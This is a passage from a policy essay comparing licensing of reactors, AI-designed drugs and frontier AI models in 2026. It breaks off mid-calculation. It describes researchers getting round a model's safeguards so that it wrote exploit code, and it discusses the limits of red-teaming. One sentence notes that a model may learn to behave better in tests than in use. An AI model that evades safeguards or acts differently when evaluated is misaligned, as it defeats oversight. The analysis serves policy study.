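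Executive Order 14300 probably sped up reviews that were already getting faster. Hermes 2 received its permits six months before the order, after a 16-month review, although its close resemblance to the first Hermes helped. X-energy, which designed the Long Mott reactor, attributes that reactor's early permit partly to reforms that Congress made over the past six years, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026).

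The figure for Clinch River also leaves out the NRC's earlier review for the site's early permit, which took 43 months. Together the two reviews took 59 months. All three of the 2026 projects used the older two-step procedure, so each company must apply again before it can run its reactor. The 1989 reform was meant to spare companies the risk of that second application. These companies accepted it, presumably because a developer with a new design would rather start building than wait until every detail is final.

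There is still some sign that the NRC favors water-cooled reactors. Clinch River's reactor borrows from a design that the NRC certified in 2014, and its review was three months shorter than Long Mott's and seven months shorter than TerraPower's. Clinch River also had an early site permit, which may account for much of the difference. TerraPower's sodium-cooled reactor still got its permit first, because TerraPower had applied 14 months before TVA.

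Long Mott also shows that the NRC can now depart from rules written for water-cooled reactors without using Part 53. Its staff reviewed the plant using a method that starts from the risks of the particular design. X-energy coats each particle of fuel in layers that hold in radioactive material at very high temperatures, and expects this to justify an emergency zone reaching 400 metres from the plant instead of 10 miles (16 km). That would shrink the zone's area by a factor of about 1,600 and reduce the number of officials whose cooperation the company needs.

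None of this has produced electricity yet. Dow has not decided whether to build. It expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027, and if it goes ahead, the plant would start in the early 2030s. TVA has set no date for construction and is still negotiating over who will pay the extra cost of a first plant. World Nuclear News reported in September that the construction company Bechtel was leaving TerraPower's project. Young (2026), in *Is nuclear finally moving faster?*, finds the permits hopeful but notes that costs remain high and some projects are in trouble. Halving a three-year review helps, but it matters less if the company then spends years deciding whether it can afford the plant.

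### Independence and safety

Congress split up the AEC in 1974 because it did not want one agency to both promote and regulate nuclear power. Critics of the 2025 orders think the government is undoing that separation. Murphy reports that a think tank, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, argued in September 2026 that the orders had made the NRC less independent of politicians and weakened its power over the industry, in part because the agency must now submit rule changes to the White House for approval. President Trump also dismissed NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025 without giving a specific reason.

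Nieh, the NRC's chairman, rejects the charge, saying that the agency follows the administration's general policies, as other agencies do, but makes its own decisions on safety. He also says that staff will take longer than 18 months if they need to, but the order prohibits extensions unless the applicant is at fault. Nobody outside the agency can tell what staff will do when a review needs more time, because the reviews so far have finished on time.

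Supporters also have a reasonable case. The order points out that other energy sources carry risks, such as air pollution, that a regulator looking only at reactors will ignore. When slow licensing led Americans to burn more coal, the deaths from the added pollution did not appear in the NRC's records. It is sensible for a government to weigh those deaths against the risk of an accident. It is harder to say whether the officials who decide if a reactor is safe should also consider how badly the country needs it.

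Two of the changes bear directly on safety. The first is to the role of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the independent experts whose predecessors had warned the AEC about the breeder reactor near Detroit. Under the November rule, the committee will concentrate on new kinds of reactor and important safety issues (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)). Its chairman supports the change. The change makes sense for plants that repeat a familiar design, provided that someone notices when a plant departs from that design.

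The NRC assumes that the risk of cancer rises in proportion to the radiation dose, however small the dose. In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies estimated that a dose of 100 millisieverts would cause cancer in about 1 person in 100. On the NRC's assumption, a dose of 1 millisievert would cause cancer in about 1 person in 10,000, but it would cause none if there is a safe threshold above that level.

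The order goes too far in saying that the proportional model lacks a sound scientific basis. About 42 people in 100 get cancer anyway, so studies cannot detect an extra 1 in 10,000, and the evidence cannot firmly establish whether the model is right or wrong. In 2021 the NRC turned down petitions to abandon the model, but Murphy reports that it has now proposed changing one of its radiation rules. Looser limits could save operators money on shielding and procedures. They might not harm health at all, and if they did, nobody would be able to measure the harm.

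None of the three power reactors that got permits in 2026 has run, so the faster reviews have no safety record. The hardest decisions will be on the operating licences, because by then TVA or Dow may have spent billions of dollars on a nearly finished plant. NRC staff who find a problem will be working to an 18-month deadline, under a government that wants the reactor switched on.

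## Drugs designed with AI and the approval process

The NRC sped up its reviews, but reactors are still slow and expensive to build. Drug companies that use AI, by contrast, can find promising molecules much faster than before but still have to test them on people for years. So far AI seems to have cut about three years from the work before human trials, and has not noticeably shortened the trials themselves. These drugs are probably the first sizeable group of inventions made with AI to go through a licensing system.

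### The first decision

By 18 November 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed with AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest to approval is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. It is under priority review, and a decision is expected in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). The FDA's *Novel Drug Approvals for 2026* lists each new drug's ingredient, approval date and use, but not how its developers found it. Anyone counting AI drugs therefore has to decide what qualifies as one and rely on what companies disclose.

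Whether zasocitinib counts as a drug designed with AI depends on the definition. Nimbus Therapeutics, a small American company, discovered it after more than a decade of work on what Timmerman Report's *From Computational Discovery to a New Psoriasis Drug* (2023) calls a physics-based platform. Such software uses the forces between atoms to calculate how well a molecule should fit a target protein, whereas machine learning finds patterns in data. Nimbus combined the two to assess more than 13,000 compounds. Nimbus's head of research, Peter Tummino, said in September that "first AI-approved drug" was "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020. Takeda's programme lead was more comfortable with the label, and told Dermatology Times that the drug's strong binding was what the company expected from its "AI design features".

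Nimbus also did not need AI to find zasocitinib's target, TYK2, a protein involved in inflammation. Sotyktu, a Bristol Myers Squibb pill that the FDA approved in September 2022, blocks the same protein. The fairest description of zasocitinib is a drug that chemists chose with the help of computers.

### Zasocitinib, 2020 to 2027

Takeda agreed to buy zasocitinib for $4 billion at the end of 2022, after the drug succeeded in a Phase 2b trial. Two pivotal trials followed, one with 1,108 participants, according to RTTNews' *Takeda's Phase 3 Study of Oral Zasocitinib in Plaque Psoriasis*. After 16 weeks, 69 to 71 per cent of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11 to 13 per cent on a placebo.

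AJMC (2025) reported the first Phase 3 results on 18 December 2025. The FDA accepted Takeda's application in September 2026, so Takeda must have submitted it around July, given the usual 60-day check. If the FDA approves the drug in March 2027, the drug will have taken six to seven years to go from identification to approval. The review will account for about eight months of that, or roughly a tenth. Takeda will have waited 15 months after announcing its results, including about seven before it applied, compared with Moderna's 41 days from data cut-off to authorisation.

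Zasocitinib appears to be a considerably better drug than Sotyktu. In a trial that compared them directly, 35 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, against 14 per cent on Sotyktu. But Sotyktu will have been on sale for four and a half years when the FDA decides on zasocitinib. Two pills for the same disease need much the same trials, so their deployment lags are similar and a better design does little to help the second one catch up.

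### Rentosertib's eighteen months and nine years

Rentosertib fits the label "AI drug" better. Insilico Medicine designed it to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs, using generative AI, which proposes new molecules instead of searching through existing ones. The company also used AI to pick the drug's target, a protein called TNIK. One of the lead investigators says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before.

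| Stage | Dates | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the target and the molecule | Before 2021 | 18 months |
| Phases 1 and 2, with the gaps around them | 2021 to September 2026 | 5 years |
| Phase 3 | September 2026 to October 2029 (expected) | 3 years |
| Application and review | From October 2029 | Up to 11 months, on the investigator's estimate |

The first stage usually takes four to five years, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*, so Insilico saved two and a half to three and a half years. If approval comes in 2030, the whole project will have taken about ten and a half years instead of 13 or 14, roughly a fifth to a quarter less. The deployment lag, which starts when the product is invented, will not have changed, because the later stages will have taken as long as they would for any other drug.

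About five years passed between the start of Phase 1 and the first patient in Phase 3, including 15 months after the Phase 2a results appeared in a journal. Much of that time was not spent observing patients, since the Phase 2a trial gave 71 people the drug or a placebo for only 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres on the placebo, which is encouraging, though the trial was very small. Some of the five years must have gone on recruiting patients, raising money and preparing the next trial. COVID-19 vaccine makers cut this kind of delay when governments paid.

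The Phase 3 trial will treat about 320 patients for a year at 47 centres in China. Even if China approves the drug, the FDA may ask for evidence from American patients, so approval in the United States could come later than 2030.

Generate Biomedicines, an American company, has a similar timetable for GB-0895, an asthma antibody it says it optimised with AI. Its two Phase 3 trials need 786 people each. The first patient received a dose in January 2026, and the company expects to finish enrolling in the first half of 2028. Enrolment will take about two of the roughly three years each trial should last.

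### Drugs that failed

The AI company Exscientia and the Japanese drug maker Sumitomo jointly developed DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder. In January 2020 it became one of the first AI-designed drugs to enter human testing. The companies dropped it after Phase 1, even though it had looked safe. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* notes that such decisions can depend on competition and business strategy as well as on whether a drug works, so the companies' decision is only weak evidence against DSP-1181. But it does show that a drug discovered quickly may still never reach the market.

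Others failed for clearer reasons. Recursion's REC-994 showed limited efficacy, as *AI in Drug Discovery* reports. A treatment for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics identified with AI never got past an early trial, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). Schrödinger, which sells software for designing molecules, stopped testing its own drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 (date from IntuitionLabs) after two treatment-related deaths. The deaths are a strong argument against letting a company skip Phase 1 when its software predicts that a molecule is safe.

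### Better odds in Phase 1

The most cited figures come from a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues, summarised in *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*. The analysis covered more than 100 companies built around AI and found 75 compounds that had entered trials since 2015. Most had not yet finished a phase, so the success rates are based on far fewer than 75 compounds. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) gives newer figures for small drug companies, based on programmes whose use of AI the institute had verified. The table compares both sets of figures with the FDA's rough figures for all drugs.

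| Group | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered drugs, Jayatunga and colleagues | 21 of 24 (88%) | 4 of 10 (40%) | No results |
| AI-enabled drugs at small companies, Roland | 75%, from a "relatively small" group | Same as similar companies without AI | Too few to analyse |
| All drugs, FDA | 70% | 33% | 25–30% |

Luck strongly affects results from samples this small. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 68 to 97 per cent for 21 successes out of 24, and 12 to 74 per cent for 4 out of 10. The Phase 2 figure is therefore compatible with AI making drugs much better or much worse. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that the companies themselves reported many of the outcomes and decided which drugs to call AI-discovered.

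The size of the advantage also depends on the baseline. Jayatunga and colleagues compared their Phase 1 result with historical rates of 40 to 65 per cent, which makes the advantage look larger than a comparison with the FDA's 70 per cent would. IQVIA compared companies of similar size and still found a substantial advantage in Phase 1, so the advantage is probably at least partly real.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains why an advantage in Phase 1 might disappear in Phase 2. Phase 1 mostly tests whether people tolerate the molecule and how their bodies absorb and clear it. Software has become good at designing molecules that do well on these measures. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and a well-made molecule aimed at the wrong protein will fail. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports a less flattering explanation from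 Bender and colleagues, that most AI programmes work on familiar targets and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. Both explanations could be true, and the existing data cannot separate them.

If Phase 1 success rose from the FDA's figure of 70 per cent to 88 per cent and nothing else changed, the share of drugs that get through all three phases would rise from about 6.4 per cent to about 8 per cent. Boston Consulting Group, which published the 2024 analysis, called the net gain positive but modest, according to ProMarket. Even that gain depended on the assumption that AI drugs would do as well as others in Phase 3.

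Better odds can also save time, because a company that fails has to start again with another candidate. Failures in Phase 1 waste the least time, however. Suppose a company tests candidates one after another and each attempt at Phase 1 takes a year. At a 70 per cent success rate, it needs an average of 1.43 attempts to get a drug into Phase 2. At 88 per cent it needs 1.14, which saves about three and a half months. Now suppose each attempt to get a candidate through Phase 2 takes three years, and AI raises the success rate over that period from 40 to 60 per cent. The average number of attempts falls from 2.5 to 1.67, which saves two and a half years. Companies often test several candidates at once, so the real savings would be smaller. A gain in Phase 2 would still save far more time than one in Phase 1, but nobody has yet shown that AI improves success rates in Phase 2.

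Drugs that succeed do not get through trials any faster. Roland reports that development across the industry slowed in 2025, matching the longest time of the past decade, and that slow enrolment was an important cause. The gaps between trials grew by three months, according to the IQVIA Institute. About half the studies of AI-discovered drugs are in cancer, where the three phases take an average of 10.8 years by one estimate. Saving three years before the trials benefits patients, but it does not shorten the trials themselves, which are the longest part of development.

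### What could shorten the trials

A company can run a smaller trial if it knows in advance who will benefit. If a drug works in only a quarter of patients, its average effect in a trial open to everyone is a quarter as large, and detecting an effect that size takes 16 times as many patients. If 100 patients would be enough in a trial of responders, an unselected trial would need 1,600. With a reliable test for responders, the company could screen about 400 people and enrol 100 of them. The FDA has accepted this approach since at least 1998, when it approved the breast cancer drug Herceptin for women whose tumours made too much of a protein called HER2, together with a test for the protein.

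AI could help find such tests by searching patients' genetic and medical records, but companies have mostly used it for other things. In IQVIA's group, the largest share of programmes used AI to design molecules, and few used it to choose the disease or the patients. Most of the AI research deals that drug companies signed in 2025 were also for discovery, the stage that AI has already shortened.

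Surrogate endpoints can save more time than making trials smaller. Lung fibrosis already has one in the loss of lung capacity, and the FDA approved two earlier drugs in 2014 largely because they slowed that loss. Their trials still lasted about a year because the disease progresses slowly. A model that predicted a patient's decline from a scan at 12 weeks might shorten trials, but researchers would have to show that its predictions were still accurate when a drug had changed the scan. That takes results from several completed trials, since in prostate cancer, for example, drugs that lower PSA do not always prolong survival.

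Simulated control groups are further along. Researchers train a model on patients from past trials, then use it to predict how each new patient would have fared without the drug. In the cautious version, the trial keeps its placebo group and uses the predictions to remove some of the random variation between patients. If the predictions have a correlation of $\rho$ with the actual outcomes, a trial that would have needed $n$ patients now needs about

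$$n(1-\rho^2)$$

With a correlation of 0.5, rentosertib's Phase 3 trial would need 240 patients instead of 320. As planned, the trial should take 37 months, including 12 to treat the last patient. If the other 25 months shrank in proportion to the number of patients, the trial would be about six months shorter. Regulators might still want data from all 320 patients to check for side effects.

The European Medicines Agency endorsed a method of this kind in 2022 for some Phase 2 and Phase 3 trials. Dropping the placebo group is much harder to justify, because patients in old records may have been sicker or had worse care. In rare cases, the FDA has accepted real patients from outside a trial as the comparison group. In 2017 it approved Brineura, for a fatal childhood brain disease, based on a comparison of treated children with untreated ones from an earlier study. The untreated children declined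 so predictably that chance was an unlikely explanation for the difference.

Regulators have also accepted AI for measuring trial results. In 2025, the European agency and then the FDA qualified a tool that helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials for a fatty liver disease. A pathologist still decides the final score, but the tool should make scores more consistent, which can reduce the number of patients a trial needs. The FDA also plans to replace some animal tests of antibodies with computer models and laboratory methods, which would further shorten the work before human trials.

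The FDA issued draft guidance in January 2025 on evidence produced with AI. Under the draft, a company should state what question its model answers, how much the decision depends on the answer and what would happen if the answer were wrong, then supply evidence to match the risk. The draft does not cover the use of AI to discover drugs. A company therefore needs no extra permission to design a molecule with AI, and doing so does not reduce the testing the FDA requires.

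## Government review of AI models before release in 2026

In June 2026 the US government began controlling the release of AI models as well as the drugs that companies design with them. It forced Anthropic to withdraw two models three days after their launch, and it got OpenAI to limit another model to about 20 companies at first. These delays lasted two to three weeks. Drug licensing delays one invention at a time. People use a general AI model to write software, look for security flaws and do research in biology, so delaying the model also delays whatever they would have made with it.

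### Earlier plans for an "FDA for AI"

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two months later *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, proposed safety standards, compulsory registration and reporting, and a way to enforce the standards, possibly through licences.

Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) set out a licensing scheme for the largest AI projects. A developer would need approval before training a model and again before releasing it, much as a reactor company needs a construction permit and then an operating licence. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, reviewed the FDA's record the same year. It concluded that the agency has the most power before a product goes on sale, and that much of the agency's value came from forcing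 companies to produce knowledge about their products. Carpenter and Ezell warned in 2024 that simply copying drug licensing would suit AI badly.

Anderljung and Salvador both relied on standards that developers could read in advance. The system of 2026 began without any.

### The June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On 2 June President Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models scored high enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developers and the government would choose together.

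An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days. Industry representatives argued that the longer period would slow releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*.

On paper, the framework gave the government access to models but no veto over their release. It was voluntary, and one clause said the order did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Anthropic and OpenAI had already been letting the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.

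### Nineteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable has strong safeguards and went on general release, while only a small group of partners got Mythos, to use for defending computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company shut both models off for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

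The government's letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company later said that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tried the same exploit task on at least eight other models, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them succeeded.

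Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required", as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The licence requirement had lasted 18 days and had begun ten days after an order that disclaimed licensing.

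If Anthropic's tests are right, losing the model made the public barely any safer. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that conclusion. But the government at first gave the company only verbal evidence, and outsiders cannot check who was right unless the government publishes its reasoning.

### GPT-5.6 and the twenty companies

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). McNeal's *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (2026) reports that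 Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer".

CAISI ran more tests while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) then reported that the administration had given a "green light". A White House official disputed this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

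The official was right about the text of the June order, but OpenAI had just seen the government remove a competitor's product in one evening, and few companies would refuse a request after that. Adam Conner makes this argument persuasively in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The order set out the tests, and the export controls let the government threaten a veto. Together they come close to product licensing, except that nobody outside the process knows what evidence is enough.

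### How long was the delay?

| Model | What the government restricted | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | All public use | 12 June to 1 July | 19 |
| Mythos 5 | Use by the first US organisations to regain it | 12 June to 26 June | 14 |
| GPT-5.6 | Use by anyone outside the preview | 26 June to 9 July | 13 |

There is unusually good evidence of when GPT-5.6 would have been released without government review. Altman said publicly that OpenAI had planned an open launch for the day the preview began, which would make the government responsible for the entire 13-day delay. OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, makes this slightly less certain, because it also gives the model's greater capabilities as a reason for a phased release.

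Future delays could be longer. The order's 30 days of government access run up to a model's release to trusted partners, so a 13-day preview before the public release would bring the total to 43 days. Some of that time would overlap with testing that companies do anyway. Anthropic, for example, spent weeks with American and British government testers trying to break Fable's safeguards before launching it.

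Six weeks is much shorter than the FDA's 10 months, but AI companies also release products much faster. If a developer released a major model every three months, a 13-day wait would be about 14 per cent of the cycle and a 43-day wait nearly half. The delays would not necessarily accumulate, because a developer can work on the next model while officials test the current one. Users might stay six weeks behind without falling further behind with each release. The June export controls were harsher in this respect, because they also stopped Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models in their own work.

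The restrictions did not change which company's new model reached the public first. Fable came out 17 days before the planned launch of GPT-5.6, and even when it returned on 1 July, GPT-5.6 was still eight days from its actual launch. But if the government had restricted only Anthropic, OpenAI's model would have been on general sale for five days while Fable was unavailable.

Officials did change who got the same model first. The June order is meant to give early access to partners who can use a model to protect critical infrastructure, so that they can fix flaws before attackers get an equally good tool. This applies differential technological development to users instead of products. It works only if the right users get early access. OpenAI complained that the preview kept its best tools from cyber defenders, among others, and the June controls took Mythos away from the partners who were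 using it for defence.

### Compared with a drug application

| | New drug | Leading AI model in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Published standard | The law requires proof that the drug is safe and works, and FDA guidance explains what counts as proof | A classified test and an unpublished framework |
| Required evidence | The company's own studies, including trials on patients | None by law, though developers can let officials run tests |
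| Reasons for refusal | A letter to the company listing the problems | The letter of 12 June gave no details |
| Appeal | A hearing, then a federal appeals court | The June order creates no enforceable rights, and export-control law restricts ordinary court review |

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the measures used in testing or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which include a seven-page "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" dated 31 July (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework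 Records*). The refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) lists some remaining unknowns: which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether a participating developer may still share a model with foreign governments. The last question matters for safety as well as diplomacy because British officials helped test Fable.

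Some of this secrecy is justified. A developer could train a model to do well on a published test, which is impossible with a molecule in a drug trial, and a detailed list of dangerous abilities might help attackers. These are good reasons to hide the test questions, but there is much less reason to hide the deadlines, the list of agencies involved or the way to contest a decision. OpenAI was able to publish a fair amount about its own threshold. It reported that GPT-5.6 had found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, along with some building blocks for an attack, but had not produced a complete working attack on its own.

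### Objections to the process

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June controls "an arbitrary, post-hoc system", because officials acted after release, on a single report and with no agreed threshold for danger. Anthropic objected that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases, since no developer can yet make a model whose safeguards can't be bypassed. This objection seems right and is the most damaging criticism of the decision. Under a similar standard, drug regulators would have to withdraw most medicines, because most have reported side effects.

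Secret rules also favour the companies that have seen them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) says these are mostly large companies and that open-source developers were largely left out. A small company can't prepare for a test it knows nothing about, and may not be able to spare engineers for two weeks in Washington.

Conner worries most about political discretion. The government could name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee, or delay one company's model while approving a competitor's. Some saw the June controls on Anthropic as punishment, because the Defense Department had been fighting the company since February and trying to label it a "supply chain risk". The evidence for this is weak, since the government also restricted OpenAI, with which it had no such dispute, and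 lifted the controls on Anthropic in less than three weeks. Conner accepts that the action may have been legitimate. Still, the government gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI only a request, and without published reasons, neither Anthropic nor officials can show whether the company was singled out.

The drug lag suggests how a short delay might become a long one. Within several years of the 1962 law, FDA reviews took nearly four times as long, despite the law's deadline. Licensing officials can expect blame if they approve something that causes a disaster, but hardly anyone will notice the security flaws that defenders miss because they never received a model. The AI delays of 2026 were shorter partly because the companies and their customers complained at once. Patients in the 1960s could seldom complain about delayed drugs because they had not heard of them.

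The legal basis is also doubtful. Just Security argued after the June order that the administration could not lawfully impose licensing without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block it if it tried. Export controls avoided that test, at least for 18 days. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it unclear whether the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are speech under the US Constitution, but would still build free-speech protections into any licence for them. The 2026 system lacks the clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge that courts generally expect when the government licenses speech.

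### The case for review before release

Many critics of the process still want the government to have the power to restrict models. After losing its newest models for 19 days, Anthropic continued to support a law that would let officials block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts. Conner wants Congress to consider a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure and judicial review. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, argues that the June order created a workable structure but should have made it mandatory. The state laws already passed do not provide this power, because California's and New York's require large developers to disclose safety information, not to get permission to release a model.

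The James Madison Institute would keep review voluntary. It fears that any power to block releases will become a political tool for later administrations, and it supports a proposal for developers to share models with CAISI a few weeks before release, which is close to what the June order describes. The main disagreement is over what should happen when a developer refuses to take part or wants to release a model despite alarming test results. A voluntary system provides no way to handle either case, which may be why officials turned to export controls.

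Any such power needs a standard, and Anthropic has started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The standard would score a method of getting around a model's safeguards on four things: how much ability the method adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Amazon's method would presumably have scored low on the first measure, since weaker models could do the same work. Companies have an interest in a lenient scale, so the government would have to set the passing mark itself. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) similarly urges that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" without evidence that others can verify.

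A check before release adds more when the developer publishes the model's weights than when it keeps control of them. Anthropic runs Fable on computers it controls or rents, so it could switch the model off within hours of the export order, although attackers might already have used it for three days. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot switch off the copies other people have made, so an export order issued on the fourth day would come too late.

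## Which features made licensing work, and which made it stall

Licensing screened products fairly well in some cases and mostly caused delays in others, partly because of differences such as whether a product can be withdrawn after release. A drug company can stop shipping a medicine that turns out to be dangerous, and an owner can shut down a reactor, but nobody can recall an AI model whose weights are public. The table compares the eight cases.

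| What was licensed | If the agency is silent | Main source of delay | Size of delay | Reordering seen | Way round the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New drugs after the 1962 law | No sale (before 1962, sale after 60 days) | Longer trials and reviews | Average review rose from 7 to 27 months, and many drugs came years later than in Britain | Probably, as blood-pressure drugs waited a decade while others passed | Unapproved uses of approved drugs |
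| New drugs after the 1992 user fees | No sale, but the agency has target dates | Trials | About 8 years from first human testing to approval | Important drugs came sooner, but they already did before the fees | Unapproved uses of approved drugs |
| Cancer drugs | No sale | Waiting to see whether patients live longer | 3 years for a late-stage trial, 18 for an early-stage one | Yes, late-stage drugs before early-stage and preventive ones | Unapproved uses, while surrogate endpoints shorten some trials |
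| COVID-19 vaccines | No use | Giving doses, then waiting for infections and side effects | 340 days, including 41 between the decisive data and authorisation | None | Emergency authorisation in place of a full licence |
| Reactors, 1954 to 1996 | No building or running | Rules that changed during construction | Average wait for an operating licence rose from 21 to 82 months | None in the strict sense, though coal gained | Building a coal plant |
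| Reactors, 1989 to 2026 | No building or running | Construction and finance | 4 to 9 years for combined licences, 16 to 23 months for the 2026 permits | No clear case | Energy Department authorisation, for experiments |
| Drugs designed with AI | No sale | Trials and the gaps between them | About 9 years expected for rentosertib after its design | None yet | None for a new molecule |
| Leading AI models in 2026 | Release on paper, but companies waited | Government tests and an export order | 13 to 19 days | Not between companies, but chosen partners got one model before the public | Rival models with similar abilities |

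In seven of the eight cases, an agency that does nothing blocks the product. Those seven include both the COVID-19 vaccines and the reactors of the 1970s, so this default cannot explain why some systems stalled. It does make it easier for the agency to be slow, because ignoring an application has the same effect as refusing it.

The clearest reordering, in cancer drugs, was one that no official chose.

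### Six conditions

Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that have helped drug licensing work, and use them to judge whether similar licensing would suit AI. The reactor column below applies the same conditions to the US record.

| Condition | Drugs | Reactors | Leading AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials can identify the product | Yes, a molecule | Yes, a design on a site | Partly, because others can modify a model |
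| Officials can identify the firms | Yes | Yes | Yes for the largest developers, less so for firms that adapt their models |
| Tests measure known risks | Mostly | Partly, because serious accidents are very rare | Poorly |
| Officials can see whether a firm has tested | Yes | Yes | Only if the developer cooperates |
| Officials can see whether a firm is developing something | Yes | Yes | Probably for the largest projects, which need huge data centres |
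| The industry's structure and institutions support the rules | Yes, through doctors and insurers | Yes, through a small number of owners | Few large developers, but no equivalent of doctors |

A drug molecule is the same in every patient, so the FDA can pool results from thousands of people who took it. Slightly retraining an AI model or connecting it to new tools may give it new abilities, so officials may learn little about the new version from tests of the old one. American reactors fell between these two cases, because plants with the same reactor often differed in other ways.

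The third condition causes the most trouble. Doctors have studied liver damage from drugs for decades and know how to look for it. AI developers rely heavily on "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but the testers mostly look for harms they have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests did not include a large enough fall in house prices. A model, unlike a drug, may also learn in training to behave better in tests than in use.

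Reactor regulators prepared for a large broken pipe, but Three Mile Island began with a stuck valve. They could not test 3,000 reactors to measure how often they melted down, so they relied on calculations about hypothetical accidents. A drug trial ends after a set number of patients or deaths, but these calculations had no set endpoint because an analyst could always think of another accident. This is probably one reason reactor reviews were so open-ended.

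Licensing at the point of sale also works only if a product is harmless until then. A failed drug goes unused, but thieves could copy and use an AI model that its developer had decided not to release. Carpenter and Ezell therefore raise the possibility of requiring approval before some kinds of training. That would take many inspectors. For comparison, US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

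Carpenter and Ezell do not think AI will always fail these conditions. The first federal drug law, in 1906, let officials remove bad medicines only after they had gone on sale, and the science needed for a stricter system took decades to develop. But they warn that learning from experience is a poor plan for the most severe risks, since society may not recover from the first disaster.

### Why firms comply

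Drug companies earn more from new products than from old ones, partly because patents expire. Even a very profitable company therefore needs a steady supply of approvals. Suppose that hiding a bad trial result would earn a company $500 million, and that its future drugs are worth $10 billion. If it has a 25 per cent chance of being caught, and the FDA's distrust would then cost it 30 per cent of that future value, its expected loss is

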